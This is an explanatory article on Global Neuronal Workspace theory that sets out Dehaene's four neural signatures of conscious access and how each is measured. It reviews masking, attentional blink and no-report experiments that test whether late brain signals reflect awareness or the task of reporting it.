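# The Four Signatures of Conscious Access in Global Neuronal Workspace Theory

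## The four signatures and how each is measured

Global Neuronal Workspace theory is a cognitive neuroscience account of what happens in the brain when a person becomes conscious of something. The French psychologist Stanislas Dehaene and the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed it in 1998, building on a psychological theory by Bernard Baars. In their theory, specialised parts of the brain process incoming information without awareness, and a piece of that information becomes conscious when it sets off a sudden burst of activity that makes it available across the brain. In *Consciousness and the Brain* (2014), Dehaene described four measurable marks of this event, which he called signatures.

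Researchers dispute whether these signatures in a brain recording can show that a person has become conscious of something. The answer is important for patients who cannot speak or move, because a recording may be the only evidence of what they perceive. If the signals come instead from answering an experimenter's question, a recording could miss people who are aware but have no question to answer.

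### Conscious access and the contrastive method

The word "conscious" can describe a person's general state, as when a patient wakes from a coma, or a person's awareness of a particular thing, such as a red light. *Experimental and Theoretical Approaches to Conscious Processing* (Dehaene and Changeux, 2011) deals mainly with the second sense, in particular conscious access, the step by which information a person has processed becomes available for report, reasoning and memory. Dehaene and Changeux distinguish conscious access from attention because a target can attract attention to its location and still remain invisible.

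Some philosophers, including Ned Block, also distinguish access from experience itself, the way a thing looks or feels. Workspace theorists mostly do not, and postulate instead that the global availability of information is what people experience as being conscious of it. A reader who rejects that postulate can still accept all four signatures, but only as marks of access.

Experimenters study this step by comparing trials on which the stimulus is the same or nearly the same but the person's awareness differs. They record brain activity on both kinds of trial and subtract one recording from the other. Bachmann (2015), in *On the brain-imaging markers of neural correlates of consciousness*, credits Baars with explicitly formulating this contrastive method.

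Backward masking is one standard tool. Dehaene (2009) described a simple version in *Signatures of Consciousness*, a talk for the website Edge. A word shown on a screen for about 30 milliseconds (ms) is easy to see. If a string of letters follows in the same place within roughly 50 ms, people see only the string. With a slightly longer delay they see the word every time, and at one delay in between they see it on about half the trials. That delay is especially useful because the experimenter can sort physically identical trials by what the person reports.

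In the attentional blink, a person who consciously sees one target often misses a second that appears within a few hundred milliseconds. Masking weakens the stimulus, but here the second target is strong enough to see and is missed because attention is still on the first. A brain signal that distinguishes seen from unseen trials under both procedures is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of the mask or of the distraction.

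Researchers need a criterion for which trials count as "seen", and accuracy alone is not enough. In one experiment that Dehaene described, people who denied seeing a masked digit still judged correctly about 60 percent of the time whether it was larger or smaller than five, where guessing would give 50 percent. Researchers in this tradition therefore rely on what people say they saw. Dehaene and Changeux defend this choice by noting that, in masking, the thresholds from subjective reports and from objective performance nearly coincide across participants (r² = 0.96). This agreement gives some reassurance that the reports are honest, but it doesn't address the problem that on a seen trial the person also has something to remember, judge and report.

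A signal that is larger on seen trials may thus reflect a precondition for access (such as greater alertness just before the stimulus), access itself, or a consequence of access (such as storing the percept in working memory). Subtracting unseen from seen trials leaves all three in the result. *Using multivariate decoding to go beyond contrastive analyses in consciousness research* summarises a proposal by Aru and colleagues to vary the experimental conditions and look for a signal that differs between seen and unseen trials in all of them. In one such experiment, Melloni and colleagues varied whether participants already expected the stimulus. A response at around 100 ms differed between seen and unseen stimuli only without expectation. The late P300 wave followed awareness only when participants had to encode the stimulus into memory, and not when they already held it there. Only a response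 at 200 to 300 ms followed awareness whether or not participants expected the stimulus.

By Aru's reasoning, the P300 is then a consequence of conscious access. Dehaene and Changeux took the same experiment to mean that access itself can come earlier when people know what to expect. The data fit both readings, but if the second is right, access can't be identified by a fixed delay.

### From local processing to ignition

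In the workspace model, separate areas of cortex handle letters, sounds, movements and so on, in parallel and unconsciously. In suitable conditions, a masked word can reach areas that process meaning, even though the person reports seeing no word.

Another network of neurons, called the workspace, connects these areas. Dehaene and Changeux identify its neurons as pyramidal cells with long axons, most densely packed in prefrontal, cingulate and parietal cortex. Workspace neurons that code for one interpretation of the input support each other and, through inhibitory cells, suppress those that code for alternatives.

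Whether any interpretation wins depends on the timing of fast and slow signals. Dehaene and Changeux simulated a hierarchy of four cortical areas on a computer, with signals traveling up through fast AMPA receptors and back down through slower NMDA receptors. A brief input sends a wave of activity up the hierarchy, and stronger inputs produce larger waves. If enough activity remains when the feedback arrives, the feedback amplifies activity in the lower areas, which further excite the higher ones, and the loop sustains itself. The wave dies out if the input was too weak or a mask has already replaced it.

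This self-sustaining state is called ignition. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the "sudden, coherent, and exclusive activation of a subset of workspace neurons", with inhibition keeping the rest silent. Near the threshold, spontaneous fluctuations in brain activity determine whether a stimulus ignites the network, so the same stimulus can succeed on one trial and fail on the next. In the model, the inhibition also explains the attentional blink, because a second stimulus cannot ignite the network while the first still occupies it.

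Broadcast is the last step. The active neurons send their content along long axons to areas that serve speech, memory and planning, and the person can now name the stimulus, remember it or act on it. Dehaene and Changeux assumed this step and did not simulate it, so the model's success in reproducing ignition is not yet evidence about broadcasting.

The theory predicts that brain recordings for seen and unseen stimuli should look much alike at first, because both trigger a similar first wave of activity up the hierarchy. The recordings should then diverge abruptly, and only at about 200 to 300 ms, because feedback takes time. The additional activity should reach frontal and parietal areas, where the long-axon cells are most numerous. Dehaene and Changeux write that it would count against the theory if unseen stimuli reliably produced strong prefrontal activity, a P3b wave or synchrony across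 the brain, or if conscious perception turned out not to need ignition.

The threshold has some independent support. Mashour and colleagues cite a 2018 model that Joglekar and colleagues built from the traced wiring of macaque cortex, largely apart from workspace theory, and it also produced late, sudden ignition. This makes ignition a plausible behaviour of a cortex wired in this way, but no simulation can settle whether ignition is what makes a percept conscious.

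### What the instruments measure

The signatures in the 2014 book, following the summary in SelfAwarePatterns' *Dehaene’s global neuronal workspace theory* (2019), are these:

1. Activity in sensory areas grows stronger and leads to ignition in parietal and prefrontal circuits.
2. A slow, large P3 wave appears about 300 ms after the stimulus.
3. Gamma-band power rises late and suddenly.
4. Distant brain regions exchange information in synchrony.

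Researchers need two kinds of instrument to establish late amplification. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It locates activity to within a few millimetres but blurs its timing over seconds. In an fMRI experiment Dehaene's group published in 2001, masked words weakly activated the visual word form area, a region on the left underside of the brain that responds to written words. Visible words activated it far more, and also activated prefrontal and parietal areas. In his Edge talk, Dehaene put the increase in the word area at up to tenfold.

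These images cannot show that the increase came late, so researchers time it with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltage at the scalp, or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields outside the head. Both track brain activity millisecond by millisecond.

Visible words are also easier to identify than masked ones, which complicates the fMRI contrast. In 2006, Lau and Passingham held performance equal while varying visibility, and only activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex changed with visibility. The workspace model requires a frontal difference, and one remained, but the result suggests that some of the wider difference in other studies came from better performance.

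The P3b is a positive wave in the event-related potential (ERP), the average voltage change at the scalp that follows a stimulus. It appears over central and parietal scalp, usually 300 to 600 ms after the stimulus, and many papers call it just "P3" or "P300". Unrelated activity hides most of the response on a single trial, so researchers align many trials to the moment of the stimulus and average them. Activity with no fixed relation to the stimulus then tends to cancel out, and they measure the height of the remaining wave in microvolts. The P3a, a neighbouring wave further forward on the scalp, reflects an automatic capture of attention and can occur without awareness.

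Dehaene and Changeux explain why the P3b is a positive wave. Active workspace neurons should produce negative voltages at the surface of the cortex, and inhibited neurons should produce positive ones. Ignition inhibits many more neurons than it activates, so the net voltage is positive. Because the P3b is averaged over trials, a wave of half the usual height could mean a half-sized response on every trial or a full response on half of them. Only the second pattern is the all-or-none event that the model predicts.

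Dehaene and colleagues have tried the late wave as a bedside test. The patient repeatedly hears groups of five tones, four identical and then a different one. Occasionally all five tones are identical, and a P3-like wave follows in people who have noticed the rule. In 2009 Dehaene reported that the wave was absent in coma patients and most patients in a vegetative state, but present in most minimally conscious patients and all patients with locked-in syndrome, who are aware but paralysed. Healthy, conscious people also lose the wave when distracted, so its absence cannot show that a patient is unconscious.

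Gamma power is the strength of fast oscillations, above about 30 Hz, at one site. To measure it, researchers break the signal into its frequencies in short, successive time windows and take the squared amplitude in the gamma band, usually relative to a baseline before the stimulus. The proposed signature is a late rise in gamma power, which Dehaene's group finds mainly at 50 to 100 Hz. Unseen stimuli also produce brief, local bursts of gamma activity, particularly in the first 200 ms, but the late rise is much larger.

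Phase synchrony is a different quantity. Where gamma power describes how strong an oscillation is at one place, phase synchrony describes whether oscillations at two places keep a consistent timing relation, whatever their strength. Let Δφₙ be the difference in phase between the two sites on trial n, at a given frequency and moment. A common index over N trials is

|(1/N) Σ exp(iΔφₙ)|

It equals 1 if the phase difference is the same on every trial, and is near 0 if the difference varies at random. The formula does not use amplitude. Power and synchrony can move in opposite directions. Dehaene and Changeux describe experiments in which power between about 10 and 20 Hz fell during conscious perception while synchrony over long distances rose. So a burst of gamma power is not evidence that two areas are communicating.

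Synchrony, for its part, gives no direction. Researchers who want one often use Granger causality. They first predict the signal at site B from B's own past, and then add the past of site A to the prediction. If the variance of the error falls from σ₁² to σ₂², the Granger causality from A to B is

ln(σ₁²/σ₂²)

Granger causality from area A to area B is zero when A's past adds nothing to a prediction of B based on B's own past. Two-way exchange means positive values in both directions. Despite its name, the statistic involves no intervention, so a third area that drives A first and B slightly later can produce a positive value from A to B even when no signal passes between them.

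### How the list changed

Dehaene did not arrive at the four signatures in a single step, and their wording shifted between 2009 and 2014.

| | Dehaene's 2009 talk | Abstract of Dehaene and Changeux | 2014 book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Stronger activity in sensory areas; distant areas join in | Late amplification of sensory activity; ignition of a prefrontal and parietal network | Amplified sensory signal that leads to ignition |
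| P3b | Large P3 wave | No separate entry | Late, slow P3 wave |
| Gamma power | High-gamma activity, 50–100 Hz | No separate entry | Late burst of gamma power |
| Exchange between areas | Synchrony across distant regions | Long-distance synchrony in the beta and gamma bands | Synchronised exchange of information |

The body of the 2011 review covers the two missing items and calls the P3b the most consistent ERP correlate of visibility. It also lists four signatures from the intracranial recordings in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues, 2009), with beta-band synchrony (13 to 30 Hz) and Granger causality as separate items. The book combines these two under one heading and gives the P3 wave its own. The total of four therefore depends partly on how the items are grouped. The change also matters for testing, because a study that finds no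 gamma synchrony has not ruled out synchrony in the beta band.

Workspace theorists have since softened two of the claims. Mashour and colleagues conceded in 2020 that it was unclear whether the P3b reflects awareness, later processing or both. In *L’ignition, une signature cérébrale de l’accès à la conscience*, a lecture from the 2025–26 course at the Collège de France, Dehaene still presents ignition as a signature of access, but says the all-or-none separation of conscious and unconscious trials is true "only in first approximation". An unseen stimulus may pass through nearly all the same stages as a seen one, with weaker and shorter activity.

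One rival view places awareness earlier, in sensory cortex. Its main evidence is the visual awareness negativity (VAN), a more negative ERP over the back of the head for seen than for unseen stimuli, roughly 150 to 300 ms after onset. Another view holds that the late signals reflect the task of reporting a percept. As evidence for this, Pitts et al. (2014) found that gamma activity and the P3 depended on the task rather than on whether participants saw the stimulus.

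## The case for a late threshold event: masking and the attentional blink

If conscious access is a sudden event, some part of the brain's response should stay small while a stimulus is below the threshold of awareness, then grow steeply as the stimulus crosses it. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) looked for this pattern in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* by moving a masked digit across the threshold in small steps. Many earlier studies had compared only heavy masking with light masking, so any response that the mask weakened would look like a correlate of awareness.

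### A masked digit

Twelve people watched a screen while 128 electrodes recorded their EEG. A digit (1, 4, 6 or 9) appeared for 16 ms at one of four places around the centre. A mask of four letters then surrounded that place for 250 ms, without touching the digit. The stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA), the time from the start of the digit to the start of the mask, was 16, 33, 50, 66, 83 or 100 ms. On some trials the mask appeared without a digit. After a pause, participants judged whether the digit was larger or smaller than five, guessing if necessary, and then moved a cursor along a scale from "not seen" to "maximal visibility".

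The cursor had 21 positions, but people mostly used the two ends of the scale. Few ratings fell around 25 percent of the way along, so Del Cul and colleagues counted anything above that point as "seen". Ratings passed it on 0.3 percent of trials without a digit and on 97.4 percent of trials at the longest SOA. Between these extremes, the share of seen trials followed a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve. The team defined each person's threshold as the SOA at which the curve was steepest. The average threshold was 43.9 ms for visibility and 40.8 ms for the number task.

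The mask evokes its own brain response, which overlaps with the response to the digit. To remove it, the researchers aligned the recordings on the mask, subtracted the response to the mask alone, and realigned the remainder on the digit. This left five waves evoked by the digit. Two early waves, the P1a and the N1, did not change significantly with SOA, so the first stages of visual processing occurred even when people did not see the digit. The other three (the P1b, a posterior N2 and the P3) grew as the SOA lengthened. The N2 started at a fixed time after the digit and stopped at a roughly fixed time after the mask, as though the mask had interrupted the processing that produced the wave.

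Since three waves grew, growth alone could not identify the one that followed awareness. The authors therefore tested the shape of the growth. Visibility had jumped between 33 and 66 ms and changed little on either side, so they asked whether a wave did the same. If A(t) is the size of a wave at an SOA of t ms, the score is

[A(66) − A(33)] − {[A(33) − A(16)] + [A(83) − A(66)]}

A positive score means the wave grew more across the threshold than in the two neighbouring intervals combined. The amplitudes below, in microvolts, are invented to show how the test works.

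| Invented wave | 16 ms | 33 ms | 66 ms | 83 ms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 1 µV at every step | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 − 2.0 = 0 |
| Grows early, then levels off | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.7 − 1.1 = −0.4 |
| Jumps at the threshold | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 |

The first wave scores zero because the middle interval covers two steps, passing through 50 ms, and the outer intervals cover one each. In the real data, only the P3 had a significantly positive score. The earlier waves that changed with SOA grew quickly up to 50 ms and then levelled off, like the second invented wave.

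Del Cul and colleagues compared the P3 with the N2 directly, because a significant result for one wave and a non-significant result for another do not establish that the two waves differ. The P3 had the higher score (p = 0.021, or 0.039 after a correction for its larger size). They also checked the recordings without subtracting the response to the mask, because that response shrank as the SOA grew, so subtracting a fixed amount left false peaks. In the unsubtracted recordings, the curves for different SOAs still separated sharply at about 270 to 300 ms.

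Changing the SOA also changes the stimulus, so a second test used only trials with an SOA of 50 ms, sorted by whether the person had reported seeing the digit. Again, only the P3 differed significantly. The recordings for seen and unseen trials were the same until about 270 ms, and then the seen trials became more positive.

The P3 is the second signature. The evidence for the first, late amplification, comes from an estimate of where in the brain the scalp voltages arose. Activity first spread forward from the visual cortex and grew steadily with SOA. From about 300 ms it rose suddenly in the lower prefrontal cortex, and visual areas that had already responded became active again. Many different patterns of brain activity can produce the same scalp voltages, so the timing in this study is more reliable than the locations.

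Longer SOAs give the brain more time to process the digit before the mask arrives, which could enlarge a late wave whether or not the person becomes aware of the digit. An MEG study by Van Aalderen-Smeets and colleagues (2006), which Del Cul and colleagues cite in support, makes that explanation less likely. It used a form of masking in which visibility first falls and then rises as the SOA lengthens. Activity between 290 and 390 ms followed the same U-shaped curve, so it tracked visibility and not just processing time.

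### Missing a word that is strong enough to see

The attentional blink hides a stimulus by distraction. Sergent, Baillet and Dehaene used it in a 2005 experiment. Dehaene presents this experiment as central evidence in *La temporalité du traitement conscient*, a lecture from the 2025–26 course. Participants watched a rapid series of letter strings. The first target was a string such as XOOX. The second, which appeared 258 or 688 ms later, was a word such as CINQ (French for "five"). They identified the first target and rated how visible the word had been.

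People often missed the word at the short delay. As with the masked digit, their ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale. Varying the delay changed how often people saw the word, but they rarely reported seeing it partially.

Unseen words evoked a normal P1 at 96 ms and a normal N1 at 180 ms. The recordings for seen and unseen words diverged at around 270 ms, close to when they diverged in the masking study. The N4, a negative wave at 348 ms, appeared regardless of visibility, so a late wave does not necessarily track awareness. The N3 at 300 ms, the P3a at 436 ms and the P3b at 576 ms did depend on visibility, strongly and nonlinearly, with large responses to seen words and small ones to unseen words.

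Workspace theory explains the blink by proposing that the first target keeps the second out of the workspace. One result that Dehaene cites fits this explanation. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2009) made the first target so faint that people saw it only sometimes, and the blink occurred only on trials when they saw it.

Two related experiments connect the late wave to when people think they perceived something. Sigman and Dehaene (2008) asked people to compare a number with a reference and then judge the pitch of a tone, with both stimuli easy to perceive. When the tone came while the number task was still under way, the tone's early negative wave kept its usual timing, but its P3 came late. In a similar task with a tone followed by a letter, Marti and colleagues (2010) asked participants when the letter had appeared. Participants placed it at or after the end of the first task and did not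 notice that their processing of it had been delayed. The P3 thus appears to shift with the perceived time of a stimulus. But the decision about the second stimulus shifted too, so these experiments don't establish whether the P3 follows the perceived time or the decision.

### How firm the two results are

The masking study had only 12 participants, and its comparison of seen and unseen trials included only nine, because three had too few trials of one kind. Del Cul and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics were weak and that the P3 effect could be a false positive. They think this is unlikely because two separate tests agreed and the theory had predicted the result. The attentional blink experiment adds support from a different method, but it is not independent confirmation because Baillet and Dehaene worked on both studies.

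Small samples matter even more for the waves that showed no effect, because a study of nine people could easily miss a modest difference between seen and unseen trials in an early wave. The paper acknowledges that a more sensitive method might find a correlate of awareness before 270 ms.

At an SOA of 50 ms, even digits that people said they had not seen evoked a larger P3 than the mask alone, though a smaller one than seen digits did. Del Cul and colleagues reconcile this with workspace theory by arguing that unconscious activity can reach the same areas but is weak there and soon fades.

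Another possible explanation is how the ratings were scored. "Not seen" included every rating in the lowest quarter of the scale, so participants may have glimpsed the stimulus faintly on some of those trials. This would explain the P3 without treating it as unconscious, but it requires partial awareness, which a strict all-or-none view rules out. On either explanation, a small P3 is not enough to show that a person saw the stimulus, because the size and duration of the P3 also matter.

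The two experiments also gave different results for the wave just before the P3. In the masking study, the N2 failed both tests. In the blink study, the N3, which peaked at 300 ms, already separated seen from unseen words. Researchers who place awareness earlier have found such an effect with masking too. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* reports a visual awareness negativity (VAN) at 200 to 240 ms that consistently distinguished visible from masked stimuli. However, the masks in that experiment followed after only 16 ms and removed even the waves before the VAN, so a difference at 200 ms might reflect how much visual information survived the mask rather than awareness itself. Del Cul and colleagues had varied the SOA in small steps to avoid this problem, but their test of the N2 was too small to rule out an early effect.

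### Why a steep curve is not enough

The averaged P3b is ambiguous across the whole sigmoid. If a full response of size H occurs on a proportion p of trials and no response occurs on the rest, the average is pH, which follows a sigmoid whenever p does. But a response that occurs on every trial, and whose size increases faster near the threshold, can produce exactly the same average curve.

Sorting the trials by report does not solve the problem, because a graded response varies from trial to trial, and people may say "seen" whenever it is strong enough. Seen trials would then have a larger average P3 even if no single trial contained a sudden jump. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* that graded and sudden responses differ in how much they vary between trials near the threshold, a difference that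 averaging hides.

The visibility ratings are better evidence for an all-or-none event because each rating comes from a single trial. But the gap in the middle of the scale has not appeared consistently. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* lists studies in which people reported medium visibility for masked words, geometrical shapes, moving dots and faint gratings. It also cites a follow-up by Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn that did not reproduce the gap for words in the attentional blink. The paper's own model, which uses only continuous quantities, described visibility judgments adequately. *Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness* adds that the pattern of ratings depends on the stimulus, the task and how each person interprets the scale.

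Even a perfectly consistent gap would need interpretation, because someone could give the same rating to full awareness of a blurred digit and slight awareness of a sharp one. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* argues that current methods cannot separate these cases, so a steep visibility curve cannot establish that awareness itself is all-or-none.

The evidence from brain recordings is mixed. *Identifying content-invariant neural signatures of perceptual vividness* tested two models relating MEG activity to people's visibility ratings, one with graded levels and one with discrete states. The discrete model predicted brain activity only between about 100 and 500 ms after the stimulus. The graded model predicted it through most of the trial, and was significantly better than the discrete model for the majority of the trial.

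Marti and Dehaene (2017) found signs of both patterns. They showed people 12 images at nine per second and asked them to report the one inside a green frame. They then trained programs called decoders to recognise each image from the brain recordings, and found two stages of selection. A decoder trained on activity at 170 ms showed a partial, graded boost to several images near the frame. One trained at 370 ms showed a discrete choice of one image, which matched people's reports, including their errors. Dehaene takes the second stage to be entry into the workspace. If so, graded brain activity is compatible with a later sudden event.

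### What the 2025 model adds

In *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (2025), Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues, including Dehaene and Sergent, simulated how all-or-none trials could produce a sigmoid detection curve in a realistic cortex. Their model contains 40 areas of the macaque cortex, with connection strengths taken from anatomical tracing. They injected a weak current into the model's primary visual cortex for 50 ms and counted a trial as a detection if one prefrontal area then stayed active at more than 15 spikes per second. The detection rate rose along a sigmoid as the current increased, yet every trial ended in either a high or a low state of activity.

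One explanation for this split, or bifurcation, uses a smaller circuit of one excitatory and one inhibitory population. At rest, the circuit can settle at a low or a high level of activity. Between these levels is a tipping point, below which activity falls back and above which it climbs. The stimulus temporarily removes the low resting level, so activity begins to climb. When the stimulus ends, the low level returns, and activity falls back to it unless it has already passed the tipping point. Random noise makes the climb faster on some trials than on others, so the same stimulus can push activity past the tipping point on one trial but not on another. A stronger stimulus is more likely to do so.

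Two results came from the anatomy and were not built into the model. Only one prefrontal area was tuned to have two stable levels, but about 17 areas, mostly frontal and parietal, switched together. The model also produced realistic ignition only when slow NMDA receptors made up a smaller share of excitatory receptors in association areas than in sensory areas. Receptor measurements from macaque cortex showed the same decline along the hierarchy (r = −0.81).

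The model fits the first signature less well. Activity in its primary visual cortex was nearly the same on detected and missed trials and soon returned to baseline. Feedback from the ignited areas mostly inhibited lower areas. Del Cul and colleagues had predicted a second, late peak in visual areas, and their source estimates appeared to show one. The 2025 model therefore supports a sudden frontal and parietal event but not late amplification in early visual cortex.

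Klatzmann and colleagues simulated the detection of faint stimuli and left masking and the attentional blink to future work. Their model does not include a report, because they define a "detection" as sustained prefrontal activity. The model can explain how this activity starts abruptly, but they assume that the activity corresponds to seeing. They accept that their mechanism could be correct even if workspace theory is wrong and ignition is not a signature of conscious access.

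## Whether the late signals reflect awareness or the task of reporting it

Participants in the masking and attentional blink experiments answered questions about the stimulus on every trial, but they had a percept to judge only on seen trials. The contrast between seen and unseen trials therefore mixes awareness with postperceptual processing, such as deciding, remembering and preparing a response.

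*Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* illustrates the difficulty with a refrigerator light. The light is on whenever someone opens the door to check, so checking cannot show whether it is also on when the door is closed. Similarly, an experimenter who asks about every stimulus never records awareness that occurs without a question.

The critics' argument is mainly about the memory and judgement behind the answer, not the button press, because people also press a button when they have seen nothing. *Effects of a Manual Response Requirement on Early and Late Correlates* found that having to respond by hand did not explain the late positive wave in hearing.

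### Seeing without having to answer

Pitts et al. (2014) separated awareness from reporting by using inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice a visible stimulus because they are busy with something else. Participants worked on a distracting task while a shape appeared more than 200 times over about ten minutes, and roughly half of them never noticed it. The experimenters then asked about the shape, which made everyone aware of it, and had participants continue the same task. Participants had to judge the shapes only in a final phase.

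The P3b and the gamma activity appeared only in the final phase, although participants had also been aware of the shapes in the phase before. They had little chance of missing the shapes, which stayed on the screen for 300 ms, and many said that once they knew about them they could not help noticing them.

A 2020 masking experiment by Cohen, Ortego and colleagues found the same result for the P3b. Visible stimuli evoked the wave when participants had to report them, but not when the stimuli were irrelevant to the task. Filimonov, Koivisto and Revonsuo reviewed this experiment and 52 others published since 2020 in *New evidence and challenges in ERP and MEG correlates of consciousness* (2026), and concluded that the late positive wave reflects many processes besides consciousness.

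The review also cites Doradzińska and colleagues (2020), who found that a person's own name changed the size of the P3b even when the person was unaware of the name. A change in size is weaker evidence against workspace theory than a full P3b to an unseen stimulus would be, and Del Cul's unseen digits had already evoked a small P3.

### The masking threshold without a report

Inattentional blindness experiments use stimuli that are easy to see, so they do not test what happens at the threshold of awareness. Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024) tested this threshold in *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing* by repeating Del Cul's masking design with and without a report. They chose their electrodes and time windows using recordings from 15 people, preregistered the analysis, and tested it on 25 others.

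A face appeared for about 8 ms, and a mask followed at an SOA of 17, 33, 50, 67 or 83 ms. The researchers set the contrast individually so that each participant would see about half of the faces at the 50 ms SOA. In the report condition, participants pressed a button after every trial to indicate whether they had seen a face. In the no-report condition, they looked for a green ring, which appeared on 15 percent of trials, equally often with and without a face. They therefore attended to the right place at the right time but had no reason to judge the faces.

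In the report condition, participants saw 1, 4, 58, 89 and 95 percent of the faces as the SOA lengthened. Cohen and colleagues required a marker of awareness to follow the same curve. It should change little between 17 and 33 ms, grow significantly from 33 to 50 ms and from 50 to 67 ms, and change little thereafter. The table compares the waves with this pattern, and "same" marks a difference that was not significant. The N170 is a negative wave that faces evoke at about 170 ms. It is hard to separate from the visual awareness negativity (VAN), so the team treated the two as one. The fronto-central N2 is a negative wave over the front and centre of the scalp, measured here at 250 to 290 ms.

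| Wave | Condition | 17 to 33 ms | 33 to 50 ms | 50 to 67 ms | 67 to 83 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required pattern | | same | larger | larger | same |
| P1 | No report | larger | larger | same | same |
| P1 | Report | larger | larger | same | same |
| N170/VAN | No report | larger | larger | same | same |
| N170/VAN | Report | larger | larger | larger | smaller |
| Fronto-central N2 | No report | same | larger | larger | same |
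| Fronto-central N2 | Report | different | same | same | smaller |
| P3b | No report | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| P3b | Report | same | larger | larger | larger |

When participants did not have to report what they saw, the P3b did not rise significantly above zero at any SOA, even at 83 ms, where people in the report condition saw nearly every face. When they did have to report, it grew around the threshold, as Del Cul and colleagues had found. But it also kept growing between 67 and 83 ms, when the share of seen faces rose only from 89 to 95 percent. So even with a report, the P3b did not simply follow whether people saw the face, and it may partly reflect how easily or confidently they could judge it.

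Cohen and colleagues also tested for stable patterns of late brain activity, which workspace theorists had linked to awareness. They trained decoders to distinguish trials with a face from trials without one, then tested each decoder at other moments in the trial. If a decoder trained on activity at 400 ms still works at 600 ms, the brain has maintained the pattern that the decoder relies on. In the report condition, stable patterns began at about 300 ms once the SOA was long enough for people to see some of the faces. In the no-report condition, decoders worked only close to the time they were trained on.

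Only the fronto-central N2 met all four requirements, and only when participants gave no report. Two of the requirements are met by "little or no difference", which a study of 25 people could find even if a real difference existed. The team also found that a curve fitted this wave better than a straight line, but a curve has more freedom to fit five points, so this result adds little evidence.

### A sudden split without a task

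The best reply to the critics comes from an experiment by Sergent and colleagues in which the P3b also disappeared. They looked for the bifurcation itself by measuring how much the response varied between trials.

Suppose that a fraction p of trials produces high activity and the rest produce low activity, that the two levels are d apart, and that ordinary noise adds a variance of σ² to both. The total variance is then

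σ² + p(1 − p)d²

The second term is zero if every trial is high or every trial is low, and it is largest when p = 0.5. If d is 4 µV, the split adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 16 = 4 µV² at the threshold, but only 1.44 µV² when p is 0.1 or 0.9. A response that grows gradually on every trial need not vary most at the threshold. The increase is small compared with the noise in EEG. With an invented but plausible noise level of 10 µV, the standard deviation would rise from 10 to about 10.2 µV, so the test needs many trials.

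Sergent and colleagues played vowels to 20 people at five loudness levels in continuous noise, with 160 trials per level. In an active session, participants identified each vowel and rated how well they had heard it. In a passive session on another day, they heard the same sounds but had no task involving them. Between trials they answered quiz questions, reacted to a green circle or said what was on their mind.

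In the active session, response variability was flat or rose steadily with loudness during the first 200 ms. After about 250 ms, it peaked at the loudness where people heard roughly half of the vowels. A graded model fit the single trials better up to 250 ms, and a bifurcation model fit them better for most of the period from 250 to 700 ms.

Without a task, the P300 disappeared, and a negative wave replaced it at the top of the head. But other activity continued until about 700 ms, and after 300 ms its variability again peaked at intermediate loudness. A decoder trained on the active session detected nearly all of this late passive activity, but one trained on the passive session detected only part of the late active activity. Sergent and colleagues infer that the late wave in the active session combines two overlapping components, one reflecting conscious access and the other, a P300, reflecting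 the decision.

Asking participants what was on their minds gave a rough check on awareness. They chose "the sound" 19 percent of the time, and brain activity between 250 and 700 ms after the preceding sound predicted this choice. Participants chose it more often after louder sounds, and the analysis pooled all loudness levels, so loudness may account for some of the prediction. Seven people who took part only in the passive session showed the same late activity, so a habit carried over from the active task is unlikely to explain it.

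Cohen and colleagues applied the variability test to their own masking data and found little sign of the split. Without a report, variability from 250 to 350 ms after the face rose between 33 and 50 ms but did not fall significantly between 50 and 67 ms. The fall is harder to detect because, by the formula, it should be smaller than the rise. With d at 4 µV, seen rates of 4, 58 and 89 percent would add about 0.6, 3.9 and 1.6 µV². This does not explain why the pattern was also missing in the report condition, where the P3b was large and Sergent's team had found a clear peak. The evidence for a split without a task therefore comes mainly from one laboratory's work on hearing.

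### Unasked viewers and unmeasured awareness

A no-report experiment assumes that people are as aware of the stimuli as they would be if they had to report them. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check this, because asking participants would have turned the no-report condition into a report condition. Sergent's results give a reason to doubt the assumption. When her participants had no task, the peak in variability moved to louder sounds, which the team attributes to reduced attention. If the visual threshold also shifted, the seen rates from the report condition don't reflect how often people saw the stimuli in the no-report condition, so they can't be used to judge a wave recorded there.

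This weakens the case for the fronto-central N2 more than it weakens the case against the P3b. Participants who were looking for rings presumably still saw many of the faces at 83 ms, and those faces evoked no P3b. The inattentional blindness experiments rely on a weaker assumption, because their stimuli were well above threshold and participants confirmed afterwards that they had seen them.

Viewers without a task may still think about what they see, so removing the task may not remove all postperceptual processing. Block calls this the bored monkey problem, because an animal with nothing to do might still categorise or ponder a picture. This objection does not make the P3b a better marker of awareness. If people saw the faces and thought about them without producing a P3b, the wave must depend on something more specific, such as a decision that the task requires. The objection is a bigger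 problem for signals that persist without a report, including Sergent's bifurcation, because spontaneous thoughts about a sound could also begin on some trials and not on others.

The same problem affects recordings from monkeys, which workspace theorists cite as evidence that the prefrontal cortex contributes to awareness itself. Kapoor and colleagues (2022) showed motion in opposite directions to each macaque's two eyes. The animal perceives mainly one direction at a time, and its reflexive eye movements reveal which. The researchers could decode the perceived direction from prefrontal neurons, although the monkeys did not have to report it. Prefrontal activity can therefore reflect what an animal perceives without a reporting task, but the monkeys may still have been attending to the motion they perceived or thinking about it.

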